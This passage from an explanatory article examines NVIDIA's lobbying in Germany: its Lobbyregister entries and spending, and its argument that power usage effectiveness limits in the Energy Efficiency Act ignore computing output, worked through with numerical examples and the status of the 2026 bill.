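Since 2022, anyone who regularly tries to influence the Bundestag or the federal government has had to register. A company must name its lobbyists and report its lobbying spending, in bands of €10,000, and the number of full-time posts the work takes up. It must also disclose its memberships and larger public grants. Since March 2024, companies have had to list the laws they want to influence and upload their main written statements on them. Breaking the rules can lead to a fine of up to €50,000.

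Lobbyists must also disclose jobs they held in parliament or the federal government in the previous five years. Reinhardt left the diplomatic service in 2017 at the latest, so the rule no longer covers her time there, and NVIDIA's entry lists her without mentioning that work.

The register doesn't list individual meetings, so it can't show which politicians she has met or what they discussed. It also covers only the federal level, but part of her work is with the states.

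### NVIDIA's entry

*NVIDIA GmbH* (2026), the latest entry in the Lobbyregister, names Reinhardt and Ludwig von Reiche, the managing director of NVIDIA's German subsidiary, as the company's two lobbyists. The company reports that it spent between €200,001 and €210,000 on lobbying from February 2025 to January 2026 and had 1.10 full-time lobbying posts. The previous version, *NVIDIA GmbH* (2025), lists the same number of posts and spending of between €190,001 and €200,000 for the year before. Reinhardt probably lobbies roughly full-time and von Reiche about a tenth of his time, but NVIDIA doesn't publish the split.

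From February 2021 to January 2022, before she joined, spending was between €30,001 and €40,000, according to the Lobbyregister's *NVIDIA GmbH* (2023). It has since grown at least fivefold. A full-time policy post could explain much of the increase, but the staffing figures aren't directly comparable because the older form recorded the number of employees instead of full-time posts.

About €200,000 a year is a modest budget, roughly enough for one senior employee and some expenses, and it is a poor guide to NVIDIA's access to the government. In October 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented an agreement to work more closely on AI, according to *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026), published by the digital rights site netzpolitik.org. A conversation between a chief executive and a chancellor adds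 almost nothing to a count of full-time posts. No public evidence shows whether Reinhardt worked on the agreement.

NVIDIA also belongs to nine associations and networks, including the digital industry association Bitkom, the car industry association VDA, the American Chamber of Commerce in Germany and Atlantik-Brücke. It has hired FTI Consulting to arrange meetings with federal officials and members of the Bundestag about the rules for developing and using AI in Germany. FTI reported this commission in the Lobbyregister's *Weiterentwicklung der nationalen KI-Strategie* (2025) and named three of its staff who worked on it.

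The company lists 19 fields of interest, from data protection, copyright and EU legislation to defence, banking and road traffic. Its chips go into products in most of these fields, so the list is a better guide to where a law could affect NVIDIA than to where Reinhardt spends her time. NVIDIA describes the work as talks with the Chancellery, ministries and members of parliament, and discussion events to which it invites them. It reported submitting no written statements on specific laws during the financial year in its 2025 entry, and none to date in its 2026 entry. Its lobbying therefore seems to take place mainly in conversation, which leaves little for the public to read.

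### Fewer laws on the list

On 24 May 2024, about seven weeks after Reinhardt started, NVIDIA listed four policy projects it wanted to influence. It probably did so more because the register's new rules had just made such lists compulsory than because she had arrived.

The project closest to her earlier work was Germany's implementation of the EU AI Act. The act applies directly, but each country must choose the authorities that enforce it. In the Lobbyregister's *Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), NVIDIA supported quick implementation that took account of AI's capacity for innovation. This is consistent with Reinhardt's earlier wish for the rules to take effect, but it is too general to show how strictly NVIDIA wanted Germany to enforce them.

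NVIDIA backed the government's plans in two other equally brief items, *KI-Strategie und KI-Aktionsplan* (2025), on national AI strategy, and *Unterstützung der Halbleiter/Chip-Forschungs- und Weiterbildungsstrategie* (2025), on chip research and training. It removed both, along with the item on the AI Act, on 3 November 2025 without publishing a reason. The only project left is the revision of the Energy Efficiency Act, about which NVIDIA has a more specific complaint.

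### The Energy Efficiency Act and PUE

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, passed in 2023, limits the power usage effectiveness (PUE) of data centres, among other things. PUE is a centre's total energy use over a year divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The remaining energy is overhead, mostly cooling and losses in the power supply, and a data centre with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0.

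In the Lobbyregister's *Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (2026), NVIDIA accepts that PUE is widely used and readily available, but argues that it is out of date because it covers only energy input, not computing output. NVIDIA says this reduces the incentive to develop more environmentally friendly computing. It wants the law to account for more than PUE, but doesn't propose a formula.

Suppose a data centre uses 12 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, 10 of them for computing. Its operator then installs new chips that do the same work with half the energy.

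| | Old chips | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 10 GWh | 5 GWh |
| Overhead | 2 GWh | 1.5 GWh |
| Total | 12 GWh | 6.5 GWh |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The data centre now uses 46% less energy for the same work, but its PUE is worse. Computing energy has halved while overhead has fallen by only a quarter, because some equipment uses power however busy the servers are. To keep the PUE at 1.2, the operator would have to cut overhead to 1 GWh, and the score still wouldn't reflect the 6 GWh saved.

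PUE can also improve when an operator wastes energy. If the original data centre left unused servers running, they might add 2 GWh of computing energy and 0.2 GWh of cooling. Total use would rise to 14.2 GWh and PUE would fall to about 1.18.

NVIDIA is right that PUE leaves out how efficiently a data centre's computers work. It measures only how efficiently the building cools and powers them. The German government makes a similar distinction in its bill to revise the act, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026). The bill defines energy efficiency in general as output divided by energy used, and PUE more narrowly as a measure of a data centre's infrastructure.

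### The case for PUE limits

Data centre infrastructure still wastes a lot of energy. A data centre that needs 10 GWh for computing uses 15 GWh in total at a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.5, but only 12 GWh at 1.2. The operator can save those 3 GWh without buying new chips. According to Burtscher, about a third of German data centres already meet future PUE requirements, while another third of those that reported individually are above 1.5. The figures are incomplete, because only 319 of an estimated 2,000 data centres had published their data under their own names in the government's new register. If operators with poor results were less likely to report, the true figures are worse.

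PUE is also easy to check, since an inspector needs only two energy readings. Useful work is harder to measure because one data centre may train an AI model while another stores bank records, and there is no obvious unit for comparing them. A regulator could choose a standard set of computing tasks, but chip makers would then have a reason to design for those tasks. NVIDIA hasn't explained in the register how it would solve this.

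NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the answer, because a law that rewarded work per unit of energy would encourage operators to replace old chips with the faster ones the company sells. In *Germany Builds Its AI Autobahn With NVIDIA*, the company writes that Germany is installing tens of thousands of NVIDIA graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. NVIDIA's commercial interest is a good reason to also count the energy and materials needed to make the replacement chips, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

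Efficient chips also don't guarantee that total energy use will fall. If the operator in the example used its new chips to do three times as much work, computing would take 15 GWh. With 3 GWh of overhead, the data centre would use 18 GWh, 50% more than before, even though each task would need only half the energy. Total electricity use by German data centres may rise too. Burtscher cites a forecast from a study for the economics ministry that it will reach about 80 terawatt-hours by 2045, roughly four times today's level.

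This last objection also applies to PUE. The enlarged data centre would score exactly 1.2, as would one ten times its size. Neither measure limits total consumption, so a government that wanted to limit it would need another rule. The two measures could also be used together, with PUE for the building and a separate test for the computers, and NVIDIA's wording allows this.

### Where the bill stands

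The government wants to reduce the Energy Efficiency Act to roughly what EU law requires. In a statement on the April 2026 draft, Bitkom (2026) argued that the EU directive requires only reporting from data centres and a cost-benefit analysis of using their waste heat. The government has nonetheless kept the PUE limits, which are a German addition.

The law firm Gleiss Lutz compares the current act with the bill that the cabinet adopted on 24 June 2026 in *Data centre update*:

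| | Current act | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum PUE, existing data centres, from July 2027 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Maximum PUE, existing data centres, from July 2030 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Maximum PUE, data centres opening from July 2026 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Time for new data centres to reach their limit | 2 years | 4 years |
| Date for matching all electricity use with renewables | 2027 | 2030 |

The changes help operators, but they don't address NVIDIA's objection, because the bill contains no measure of computing output. In the example, an existing data centre whose PUE rose from 1.2 to 1.3 would comply with both versions. A new data centre would have up to four years to get back to 1.2, however much energy its chips saved.

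In an earlier draft, the economics ministry proposed judging new data centres by their design PUE, which is calculated from the plans instead of measured in operation. Gleiss Lutz notes that operators often can't control how efficient or busy their customers' computers are, and that a value based on design would be more stable. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German non-profit that studies the effects of automated systems, wanted to keep measured PUE and opposed the looser limits. The cabinet went back to measured PUE and kept the 1.2 limit for new data centres, but relaxed the limits for existing ones. Design PUE would not have satisfied NVIDIA either, because it also leaves out the work the computers do.

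LobbyControl, which campaigns for more transparency in lobbying, believes that industry had already shaped the debate by November 2025. That month the government promised to cut the act back to EU requirements, with special attention to data centres, and LobbyControl saw industry's arguments in the wording of the promise. Even if LobbyControl is right, this doesn't show how much influence NVIDIA had, because many companies wanted lighter rules and the bill doesn't include the change that NVIDIA asked for in the register.

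The Bundestag scheduled the bill's first reading for 24 September 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie*). The following day, Bitkom called for more practical requirements and rules in line with the rest of Europe. Industry and environmental groups also disagreed before the economics committee's hearing in October (Oder, 2026, *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz*). The government has reason to hurry because Germany missed the EU's October 2025 deadline and faces infringement proceedings. On 23 October, Burtscher expected the Bundestag to pass the bill in November, but whether it did is unconfirmed.
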